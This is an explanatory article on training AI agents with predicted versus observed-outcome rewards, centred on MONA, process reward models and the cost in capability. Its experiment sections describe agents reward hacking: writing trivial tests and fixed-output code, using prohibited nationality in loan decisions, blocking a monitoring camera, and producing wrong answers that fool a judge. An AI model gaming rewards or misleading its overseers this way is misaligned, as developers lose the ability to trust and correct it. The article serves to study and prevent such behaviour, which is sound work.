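# What capability is lost when agents are rewarded on predicted rather than observed outcomes

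## What does it mean to reward an agent on a predicted outcome?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making it more likely to act in the ways that scored well. Developers use it to teach language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. An observed-outcome reward is a score based on what happened, such as whether the answer matched the key or the program passed its tests. With a predicted-outcome reward, the score is a forecast by a person or a second model, who reads the work and estimates how good it is without seeing how it turned out.

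Developers reward agents on forecasts for two reasons. The first is that many tasks have no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) gives summaries of long documents, open-ended research and value judgements as examples. The second reason is safety. An agent rewarded on results has an incentive to produce those results, or the appearance of them, by any method that training discovers, including methods its developers would have ruled out had they understood them. Rewarding the agent on a forecast weakens that incentive, because a method that makes no sense to the forecaster gets no reward. However, the agent will also not learn good methods that the forecaster does not understand.

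### An agent that plans and then writes a program

Suppose a company asks a language model to write a program that sorts unpaid invoices by due date. The model first writes a plan and then writes the program. The *policy* is whatever determines what the model does next. In practice this is the model itself, which produces each piece of work from the request and everything written so far. Each piece is a *step*, so the plan is one step and the program is another. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) treats each line of a worked solution as a step, while *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) ends a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. The run from request to finished program is an *episode*. The reward might be the share of the company's tests that the program passes.

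Training repeats such episodes many times. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a common recipe, group relative policy optimisation, in which the agent makes several attempts at the same request. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts pass 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the tests, the average is 50 percent, so the procedure makes the last two attempts more likely and the first two less likely. The agent learns only from these differences in reward, which contain no explanation of what was good about the better programs.

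A model therefore learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that every attempt scored zero on 82.9 percent of problems in DAPO-MATH, a hard mathematics collection, for a small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. After one pass of training, the figure was still 78.2 percent. Checking against an answer key is reliable but often gives the model nothing to learn from, so developers sometimes add a forecast even where a key exists.

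### Three choices that are easy to confuse

The judge is the person, prompted language model, or reward model (a model trained to output scores) that gives the score. Replacing the company's tests with a judge changes what the score is based on. It doesn't determine whether the judge scores each step or only the finished work, or how far back a reward counts toward earlier steps. Published work often combines these three choices under the labels "process" and "outcome" supervision, which makes it hard to tell which choice made the difference.

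To reward a coding agent on an observed outcome, someone runs its program and counts the tests it passes. If the reward is based on a predicted outcome, a judge instead reads the program and estimates whether it works. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge is a language model that reads a mathematics problem and a solution, without the answer key, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the fraction of favourable votes, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75.

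A judge can score the plan and program together or separately. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution separately. Scores for steps and for whole answers can each be predicted or observed. The vote in the last paragraph is a prediction about a whole answer, while the share of tests passed can serve as an observed score for the programming step alone.

The **optimisation horizon** is the number of steps, starting with the current one, whose rewards count when training reinforces an action. If r₁ is the reward for the plan and r₂ is the reward for the program, ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the plan according to r₁ + γr₂, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a horizon of one, training reinforces the plan according to r₁ alone.

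Suppose a judge gives a conventional plan a reward of 0.8, and the resulting program passes half its tests, which earns another 0.5. The judge gives a strange plan only 0.5, but its program passes every test and earns 1.0. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two rewards, so the strange plan scores higher, with 1.5 against 1.3. With a horizon of one, only the judge's reward counts, so the conventional plan scores higher, with 0.8 against 0.5. Whether the agent has lost anything depends on why the strange plan worked. It may have contained a better algorithm, or it may have made the tests easy.

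The judge's forecast of each plan was the same under both kinds of training, but only one kind passed reward from the test results back to the plan. Outcomes can therefore affect how earlier steps are trained even when the score on those steps is a pure forecast. In a blog post on their method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the two sources of far-sightedness "foresight-via-reward", where the judge thinks ahead when giving the score, and "foresight-via-optimization", where the training procedure adds up the rewards that came later.

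A PRM's scores can be summed over later steps or used one step at a time. *DeepSeekMath* sums them. Each token, the small unit of text that a language model writes, receives credit for the total reward of the steps that end at or after it, so an early line of a solution gains if later lines score well. Agrawal and colleagues give the usual reason for summing, which is that a step may look good in isolation but not lead to a good result. Uesato and colleagues instead treated each step as its own episode when they trained with a PRM. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, the procedure kept the one with the highest score, and no later score could change that selection.

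### Where outcomes still enter

The table compares five methods on these choices. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains an agent over a short horizon, rewarding actions that a judge approves of after considering their likely long-term effects.

| Method | Score rests on | What receives a score | How far back reward counts | Where outcomes enter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
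| Final-answer checking | Result | Whole answer | Whole answer | In every reward |
| Judge scoring whole answers | Prediction | Whole answer | Whole answer | Nowhere, if the judge has no key |
| PRM in ordinary reinforcement learning | Prediction | Each step | All earlier steps | Possibly through the labellers, if they saw the key |
| PRM with labels from finished attempts | Prediction learned from results | Each step | Usually all earlier steps | Through the PRM's labels |
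| MONA | Judge's approval, sometimes alongside immediate results | Each step | That step only | Not in the approval; possibly in a step's immediate reward |

A PRM trained on labels from finished attempts is the case most likely to mislead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built one without human labellers in *Math-Shepherd*. To label a line in a solution, they had a language model complete the solution from that line eight times and compared the final answers with the key. If three were right, the line's "soft" label would be 3/8, and its "hard" label, which requires only one success, would be 1. They trained the PRM on hard labels. The PRM later scores new solutions without access to their results, and in that sense it predicts. But it learned what a good step looks like from attempts that succeeded, including some whose success no person could have foreseen. An agent trained on its scores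 can therefore pick up strategies that human approval would have missed, as well as any flaws in the original comparison with the key.

Human labels can also reflect known outcomes. The annotators who marked steps for Uesato and colleagues had the reference solution, so they knew the right answer when they judged the reasoning. That is much easier than predicting where a line of reasoning will lead.

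Farquhar and colleagues set a stricter rule in MONA, where approval must not depend on observing what an action led to. This excludes labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*. Foresight-only feedback consists of scores given before the consequences are known and never revised in light of them, while hindsight feedback comes from a judge who has seen the consequences, real or simulated. MONA's rule applies to approval, but a step can also earn an immediate reward. In one of their experiments, the agent writes tests and then code, and the code step is rewarded for the number of tests passed. MONA prevents that result from affecting the reward for the test-writing step.

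Of the five methods, only a judge that scores whole answers without an answer key keeps outcomes out of the agent's training by design. A PRM does so if its labellers worked without the key, and MONA does so if approval supplies every reward. Comparing final-answer checking with a PRM like the one in *Math-Shepherd* shows little about what is lost by giving up outcomes, since both methods use them.

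### Measuring what is lost

The natural measure of the cost is the competitiveness gap:

competitiveness gap = true performance after observed-outcome training − true performance after predicted-outcome training

Everything else should be equal, including the starting model, the tasks and the amount of training. True performance is how well the agent does what its developers wanted, measured by a check that training did not use. If the invoice agent passes 80 percent of a fresh set of tests after training on results and 74 percent after training on forecasts, the gap is 6 percentage points. A negative gap means training on forecasts produced the better agent.

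A higher reward did not mean better performance in the write-tests-then-code experiment, in which Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short Python problems. A language model scored the agent's tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, then code that did little more than pass them. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training ended with the higher reward, but MONA ended with the higher score on good tests that the researchers had held back. The extra reward under ordinary training came from cheating, so comparing rewards alone would wrongly suggest that MONA had made the agent less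 capable.

When a judge supplies the reward, a rise or fall in reward also doesn't prove that ability has changed in the same direction. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained two language models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems, using a judge that answered only yes or no on whether a solution was correct. During training, the judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy on 200 held-out problems stayed flat or fell. The models were learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is called judge exploitation.

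The held-back check is also imperfect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) points out that comparing final answers lets through solutions that reach the right number by wrong reasoning. How often this happens depends on the model. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model only on final answers to grade-school problems, for at most five rounds, and human raters found a mistaken step in about 20 percent of the solutions with correct answers. That estimate is rough, ranging from 8 percent if both raters had to object to 32 percent if only one did. These mistakes may not matter to a user who needs only the number, but they matter to a student who needs the explanation, and a competitiveness gap computed on final answers would leave them out.

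Many papers report the share of the gap that a method closes instead of the gap itself. The usual measure is "performance gap recovered", which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) defined for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels. More generally, it is the new method's score minus the baseline's, divided by the ceiling's score minus the baseline's. If the baseline scores 60, training on outcomes (the ceiling) scores 80 and the new method scores 70, the method has gained 10 of the 20 available points and recovered half the gap. Zero means no improvement on the baseline, and one means the method has reached the ceiling.

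Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6 percent with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the sole judge, and at 77.3 percent with the answer key, a gap of only 4.7 points. With debate, in which the model also plays a critic who attacks each solution before the judge votes, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, which recovered 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy under the sole judge declined after its peak, so a later measurement would have found a wider gap.

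The percentage of the gap recovered also depends on the baseline, so two papers' percentages are comparable only if their baselines are. Burns and colleagues set zero at the weak supervisor's own performance, whereas the 45 percent figure is measured from the performance of the stronger model after training on the judge alone. The judge in the debate experiment solved 66.7 percent of the same held-out problems. Measured from that baseline, debate would have recovered about 76 percent of the gap with no change in the agent.

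## What could such an agent fail to learn, in principle?

An agent trained on forecasts can miss a good strategy if the judge expects it to fail. Suppose the company with the unpaid invoices already has a program for sorting them, and the agent can either patch it (plan A) or replace it (plan B). Plan A succeeds with probability 0.6. Plan B requires the agent to move years of records into the new program, which is hard. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent does this well and 0.1 if the agent does it badly.

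The judge scores the plan before anyone has attempted the follow-up. A judge who expects the follow-up to go well with probability p therefore values plan B at

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

At p = 0.3, plan B is worth 0.34 to the judge and plan A is worth 0.6, so the judge approves plan A. But if the agent can do the follow-up well 95 percent of the time, plan B would succeed with probability 0.86. With an optimisation horizon of one, training would still teach the agent plan A, which is 26 percentage points less likely to succeed.

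The judge's preference switches from one plan to the other at p = 0.625, where both plans are worth 0.6. The table shows the case where the agent fully learns whichever plan scores higher.

| Judge's p | Judge's value for plan B | Plan approved | Agent's success | Loss against plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.34 | A | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.62 | 0.596 | A | 0.60 | 0.26 |
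| 0.63 | 0.604 | B | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | B | 0.86 | 0 |

Raising p from 0.30 to 0.62 makes the judge much more accurate but doesn't help the agent at all on this task, while raising it to 0.63 removes the whole loss. Across many tasks with different thresholds, the average loss could still shrink smoothly as judges improve.

A judge can also overestimate how often the agent will do the follow-up well. If p is 0.8 but the actual rate is only 40 percent, the judge predicts that plan B has a 74 percent chance of success and approves it. The agent then succeeds 42 percent of the time, 18 points less than with plan A.

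The agent can fail to learn a plan even when the judge is right. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to construct approval. In one, the judge asks whether an action would help if the judge had to finish the task. In another, the judge assumes that the agent will finish it. If the judge would manage the follow-up 30 percent of the time, p = 0.3 is an accurate answer to the first question, but the agent still never learns plan B. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first option among the safest but probably too conservative, since the judge must be able to complete every plan that earns approval.

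### What good step scores guarantee

Reinforcement learning theory describes this situation with three quantities. Let μ be the policy that the judge imagines taking over after the current step. The value V(s) of a situation s is the total reward to expect if μ acts from there on. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent first takes action a and μ then takes over. The **advantage** is the difference between them:

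Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than what μ would do on average. In the example, suppose μ chooses plan A but would do the follow-up well 30 percent of the time if it had to attempt it.

| Situation | Action | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Choose plan A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Start | Choose plan B | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| After plan B | Do the follow-up well | 0.90 | 0.34 | +0.56 |
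| After plan B | Do the follow-up badly | 0.10 | 0.34 | −0.24 |

The advantages of μ's actions average to zero in every situation. After plan B, for example, 0.3 × 0.56 − 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.

Advantages are useful because they add up. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result now called the performance difference lemma. They stated it for tasks with discounted rewards and no fixed end. For an episode of H steps without discounting, it takes this form, where J is a policy's expected total reward and π is the agent's policy:

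J(π) − J(μ) = expected sum of Adv(s, a) over the H steps, with π choosing the actions

This holds because each advantage equals the expected immediate reward, plus the value of the next situation, minus the value of the current one. In the sum, the value of every intermediate situation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the total reward that π earns minus the value of the starting situation, which is J(μ).

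The lemma yields a guarantee for an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose every score from the judge is within ε of the true advantage, and the agent always takes the action with the highest score. Because μ's actions average zero advantage, at least one available action has an advantage of zero or more, and the judge scores that action at −ε or higher. The agent's choice scores at least as high, so its true advantage is at least −2ε. Over H steps,

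J(π) ≥ J(μ) − 2εH

With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, the worst-case loss is 0.4. If the imagined policy succeeds 90 percent of the time, the agent is guaranteed only a 50 percent success rate, even though each score is off by at most one percentage point. The loss would be that large only if the judge's errors misled the agent by the full amount at every step. Errors in different directions would usually cause a much smaller loss.

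The guarantee compares the agent with μ, the policy the judge assumes, and does not limit how far the agent can fall below the best policy. If ε is zero, the judge's scores match the table exactly, and the agent chooses plan A. It succeeds 60 percent of the time, the same as μ. This meets the guarantee but is 26 percentage points below what the agent could achieve.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an agent at least as good as an expert if approval equals the value of continuing with the expert's policy, and the best possible agent if approval equals the value of continuing with the best possible policy. MONA therefore doesn't inherently prevent an agent from reaching the optimum. How much the agent loses depends on how good a continuation the judge can imagine.

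More training doesn't remove the loss. Kakade and Langford point out that a policy can look nearly impossible to improve in the situations it visits and still be far from the best, because the best policy visits other situations. An agent that always chooses plan A never attempts the follow-up, so its episodes contain no evidence that it could do the follow-up well. Kakade and Langford propose starting some episodes from a wider range of situations. For the invoice agent, a developer could start some exercises with plan B already under way.

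### Adding the scores over the whole episode

The same judge, with the same opinions, can teach the agent plan B if training sums the scores. Choosing plan B costs the agent 0.26. It then does the follow-up well 95 percent of the time, for +0.56, and badly 5 percent of the time, for −0.24, which averages 0.52. The sum is +0.26, compared with zero for plan A. This is exactly the improvement in success from 0.60 to 0.86, as the lemma requires. (That the plan's initial penalty is also 0.26 is a coincidence of the numbers.)

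The judge still disapproves of plan B when the agent proposes it. But the judge recognises a good follow-up when it appears and scores it highly, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits the plan with that later score. This doesn't require anyone to observe whether the new program worked. In this example, shortening the optimisation horizon causes the loss of capability, and scoring individual steps does not add to it.

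*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves the general version. The advantage function of any policy μ, even a poor one, can serve as the reward for each step, and the policy that maximises the summed advantages also maximises the original reward. This follows from the lemma, since the sum for a policy π equals J(π) − J(μ) and the agent can't change J(μ). If every score is within ε of the true advantage, the sum for any policy is off by at most εH, so the policy with the highest sum loses at most 2εH. That is again 0.4 for 20 steps and ε = 0.01, but the loss is now measured from the best possible policy instead of the one assumed in the judge's scores.

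The result depends on using advantages. Jia and colleagues also construct a task in which an agent that maximises summed Q-values ends up at least a third of the reward scale below the best policy. The invoice example shows how this can happen. If plan A has a routine second step that leaves its chance of success at 0.6, its Q-values add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Plan B's Q-values add up to 0.34 + 0.86 = 1.2, so the plans tie although plan B is far better. If the agent did the follow-up well 90 percent of the time instead of 95, plan B's sum would fall to 1.16 and the agent would choose plan A, even though plan B would succeed 82 percent of the time.

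Summing Q-values repeatedly counts the prospects at the start of each step, V(s), whereas summing advantages counts only how each step changes them. With a horizon of one, the choice makes no difference because subtracting V(s) from every option leaves their order unchanged. It matters for many process reward models. Jia and colleagues classify the one in *Math-Shepherd* as based on Q-values.

Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that one-step policy improvement is not necessarily the best choice, and that policies that look several steps ahead have performed conspicuously better, for instance when combined with tree search. In the invoice example, a two-step horizon is enough to recover plan B. But a longer horizon does not always help. Farquhar and colleagues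 give a small decision problem in which an agent earns 91 if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead, because the path that looks better after two steps ends badly. Only optimisation over the full episode is certain to earn the most reward.

The write-tests-then-code experiment showed that earning the most reward is not always desirable. If the follow-up to plan B had only fooled the judge into giving a high score, the agent would still have learned plan B from the summed rewards.

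A developer can sometimes recover plan B by making the step larger, without lengthening the horizon. If the agent submits the plan together with the finished follow-up, the judge sees that the work was done well and forecasts 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps as large as the judge can evaluate accurately. But larger steps also give the agent more opportunity to cheat within a single step, and MONA does not prevent that kind of cheating.

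### Whether step scores contain more information

Step scores probably make up for less of this loss than they seem to. They show where an episode went right or wrong, which might let the agent learn from fewer attempts, but Jia and colleagues prove in their main theorem that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow as a power of the number of steps.

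The theorem concerns a fixed collection of recorded episodes, each with only a total reward. The learner looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step, choosing the one whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and hands the data to any algorithm that needs them. For any policy π, the error in its estimated performance is at most proportional to

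H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded episodes, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, or how well the records represent what the new policy would do. If everything else stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many episodes for the same bound. That is a large increase, but far smaller than if the required number of episodes doubled with every added step.

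The main assumption is coverage, measured by C. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded policy did. If the records contain no attempt at plan B, the ratio is infinite and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to plan B.

Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between two options, and the new policy always takes an option that the recorded policy took half the time. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, C is only 2. The ratio for the whole sequence of choices is 2²⁰, or about a million. Earlier analyses relied on the larger ratio, but the theorem shows, surprisingly, that the smaller one is enough.

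Language models, however, may not benefit from the smaller ratio. A model that writes one token at a time chooses each token based on all the text so far, so its final situation contains the whole episode. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering situations is then essentially the same as covering whole episodes, and that C can grow exponentially with episode length. The theorem is more informative for tasks such as robotics, where many different histories lead to the same situation.

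The theorem also compares true step rewards with their true total. A judge's forecasts are neither, so the theorem doesn't show that training on forecasts matches training on outcomes. It does challenge the idea that step-by-step scoring can supply information that outcomes lack. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap found in practice between step-by-step and outcome-based training probably comes from the learning algorithms.

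Their proof covers only data collected in advance, but in most reinforcement learning of language models, the agent generates new attempts as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to that setting. Under a similar coverage condition, its algorithm needs at most about H times as many episodes as a comparable method that sees every step's reward.

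But they also constructed an exception, a family of two-step tasks whose reward depends on d unknown quantities. The number of episodes a learner needs grows roughly as d² with step rewards, but exponentially in d with only the total reward. Step rewards can therefore be far more informative in some tasks, although nobody has shown that mathematics or coding problems resemble this family.

Training on outcomes may also fail to find plan B. Suppose the agent at first does the follow-up well only 20 percent of the time. Plan B then succeeds 26 percent of the time, so plan A still gets more reward, as it did under the judge. The agent will settle on plan B only if it learns to do the follow-up well more than 62.5 percent of the time before it stops trying the plan. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example of this problem. Learning in one state made the agent visit the other less, and the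 share of time it spent there fell from one in five to as little as one in ten million while its performance stalled.

In this example, the agent could therefore lose at most 26 points by being trained on the forecast. If training on outcomes also ends at plan A, the competitiveness gap is zero. The gap could be negative, since a judge who foresees how good the agent will become would approve plan B early and give the agent a reason to practise the follow-up.

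### Move 37 and the limits of judging

The best-known example of a strategy that a judge would have rejected comes from the board game Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because the foresight behind it surprised humans. A human judge scoring each move in advance would have given move 37 a low score, and with a horizon of one, the eventual win could not have corrected that score.

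Go is an unusually favourable case for training on outcomes, since the rules determine exactly who has won. Farquhar and colleagues warn that in less clearly defined tasks, people can't reliably tell whether a baffling strategy that earns a high reward is a discovery or exploits a fault in the reward. Move 37 shows that some baffling strategies are valuable, but a single move in a board game doesn't show how common valuable ones are in programming or office work.

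The usual reply is that judging a plan is often easier than making one, so an agent can surpass its judge without doing anything the judge would reject. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of smartphones, which are much easier to choose between than to build. Suppose a judge would come up with a good plan in one attempt out of 50 but can recognise one immediately. An agent with the same success rate that makes 200 independent proposals has a 98 percent chance of including at least one good plan, which the judge will pick out.

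Small improvements also accumulate. If the agent finds an action with an advantage of 0.01 over the judge's imagined policy at each of 20 steps, it ends up 0.2 ahead, by the performance difference lemma. It does clearly better than the judge's own policy would have, using only steps the judge approved.

Judging is not always easier, though. Leike notes that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Leike cares about whether judging is easier in the tasks people want AI systems to do.

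The invoice example suggests that a proposal is hard to judge when its merit depends on how well the agent will carry out later work. To evaluate plan B, the judge has to forecast the agent's ability as well as assess the proposal. Move 37 posed a similar problem, since its value depended on moves that nobody had yet played. By contrast, a mathematician can check a proof that they could never have found, because the proof contains everything that makes it correct.

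The agent can help by explaining its plan before the judge gives a score, which Farquhar and colleagues allow. A convincing account of how it would move the records might raise p from 0.3 to above 0.625, and the agent would then learn plan B. But training would also reward false explanations that convince the judge, and Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent argue for its plan can make cheating within a single step more likely.

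## What did training on foresight alone cost in the experiments that tried it?

The proposal to train agents on foresight alone predates today's language-model agents. In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described "approval-directed" agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. He imagined an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action after long thought, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh can consider long-term effects when rating an action, but Arthur pursues only the rating.

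Christiano acknowledged that the less able of Arthur and Hugh limits how well Arthur performs, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. In return, Christiano expected milder mistakes. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly, whereas an agent with a wrong goal may have a reason to hide the error. Christiano also expected developers to raise the limit over time by making overseers more capable along with agents.

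The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate driving onto a collapsing bridge far below taking an unnecessary detour.

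### How MONA removes the incentive to prepare later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. Where ordinary reinforcement learning would add the discounted rewards of all later steps to an action's own reward, MONA adds the judge's approval:

immediate reward + approval

The agent still acts through whole episodes and sees what its earlier steps produced. After collecting the episodes, the training procedure cuts each one into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the model in the usual way.

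Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to prove how this changes the agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next situation, which affects the next reward and the situation after that, so the agent has an incentive to control everything up to the end of the episode. With a horizon of one, it has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the judge's approval. The agent that writes tests and then code therefore benefits from writing easy tests only if the judge scores them highly.

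The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the judge about the current step. It also describes what training rewards, which is not always what the agent does. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent can set up a cheat by accident if the first move happens to look good for other reasons. A model may also cheat over several steps because of a goal it acquired outside this training.

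In the experiments' main comparisons, both methods were trained on the same scores, some of which came from observed results, such as the share of tests passed. The experiments therefore show the effect of no longer counting later rewards toward earlier steps, not the effect of replacing every observed result with a forecast.

### Two tasks in which the outcome reward misleads

In the write-tests-then-code experiment, MONA earned less reward but produced better programs. The experiment used 649 short Python problems for training and another 500 for evaluation. The test-writing score counted a tenth as much as the code score, which was the share of the agent's own tests that passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. For a typical program, the penalty was between 0.2 and 1.0, so short code was valuable.

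Both agents wrote noticeably better code after 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the agent under ordinary training had started to repeat a single trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Leaving out that call saves eight characters, which is worth 0.016 in reward. Later, the ordinary agent wrote programs that returned a fixed value whatever the input.

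The improvement under MONA came partly from the set-up. Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve problems like these, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, which gave training something to improve. Without that instruction, ordinary training still taught the model to cheat, but MONA taught it nothing new. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can recover a skill the model already had, but doesn't address whether approval can teach a skill the model lacks.

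In a second experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the agent reviewed invented loan applications. It summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor, also Gemini 1.5 Flash, lowered the reward for any summary that mentioned nationality.

The researchers built the data so that nationality would be useful. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, and then reversed a random 30 percent of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Income and expenses therefore gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, while nationality always gave it. A decision earned +1 if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't, so the best average reward without using nationality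 was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Across five runs of each method, the MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored nearly perfectly, which it could do only by using nationality. A test that changed only the nationality on each application confirmed this, as the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply while the MONA agent's barely changed.

Whether MONA lost anything here depends on what the company wants. The researchers had prohibited the use of nationality, so the ordinary agent earned its extra reward by breaking the rules. But suppose the useful clue had been a legitimate one that the judge didn't recognise, such as a pattern in the applicant's past payments. MONA would then have lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, because an agent that didn't pass the clue from the summary to the decision would be right 70 percent of the time instead of almost every time.

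The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its score, rewarding mentions of nationality, and got qualitatively the same results. They think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. This suggests that the short horizon kept nationality out of the MONA agent's decisions.

The MONA agent did learn to make better decisions. When the researchers gave its summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the copy earned only about half as much reward as the trained agent. If the trained agent earned 0.4, the copy earned roughly 0.2, which corresponds to getting 60 percent of decisions right instead of 70 percent.

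A reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether the agent did any better than the judge would by choosing actions itself. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the agent's score before training indicates how well the judge would do, because the two were the same model. True performance rose from there in both experiments, so the trained agents outperformed their judge. Shah qualified this by noting that only the agent had the "bad programmer" instruction in the programming task, and that in both tasks some of the reward came from observed results, which gave the agent information the judge lacked.

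In both tasks, the reward had a fault that an agent could exploit only by coordinating two steps. The experiments therefore show that the competitiveness gap can be negative when the outcome reward is misleading, but not how large the gap is when that reward is reliable. With a reliable reward, a higher observed reward means better true performance, and Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less observed reward "almost by definition".

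An experiment reported only in an appendix to the MONA paper hints that ordinary training doesn't always benefit from its longer horizon. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. They could have earned more by letting the agent with the higher limit win each auction for a penny, but only training over the whole series would reward this arrangement. The researchers expected ordinary training to find it. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating, and their rewards briefly rose, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The MONA agents also bid up to their limits. The researchers blame the training set-up, which had much longer episodes than the other two tasks and updated several agents at once.

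### Worse judges and longer horizons in a gridworld

In their third main experiment, Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues could vary the quality of the judge and the length of the horizon. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole, and earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole. It loses 0.01 per step and has at most 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, so the intended result is one box in the hole. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, for a reward of nearly 2.

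To simulate approval, the researchers computed the exact value of each situation to an agent that behaves as intended, then added random noise to imitate a judge with poor foresight. The agent learned by value iteration, which calculates the value of every situation backwards from later rewards. The number of backward steps sets the optimisation horizon, so the researchers could try every horizon from one step to the whole episode.

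With exact approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. With noisy approval, the agent often failed to finish the task at a horizon of one and needed a longer horizon to perform well. At longer horizons, the actual reward for pushing in a box also counts for the moves leading up to it, so the agent depends less on the judge. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent usually did the task and never blocked the camera.

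In this grid, an agent trained with no approval at all needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it cheated less than one trained with very noisy approval. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box.

An intermediate horizon counts the actual rewards of the next few steps in full and replaces all later rewards with the judge's approval. An ordinary discount, by contrast, shrinks later rewards gradually but never to zero. Rewards beyond the horizon still have an indirect effect, because they influence how the agent behaves in later steps, and that behaviour affects the rewards within the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict, although probably milder than those of optimising over the full episode.

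The best horizon also depended on how much work it took to cheat. In a version of the grid where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. A developer who knew how many steps the simplest cheat required could set a longer horizon and recover some capability, but developers rarely know that in advance.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Over ten runs of each method, agents given ordinary training learned to block the camera, while agents trained by MONA with exact approval learned the intended behaviour. MONA also corrected an agent that already cheated every time when training began, in about as many steps as training from scratch. MONA therefore steers the agent away from discovering the cheat and also stops rewarding a cheat that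 the agent already knows.

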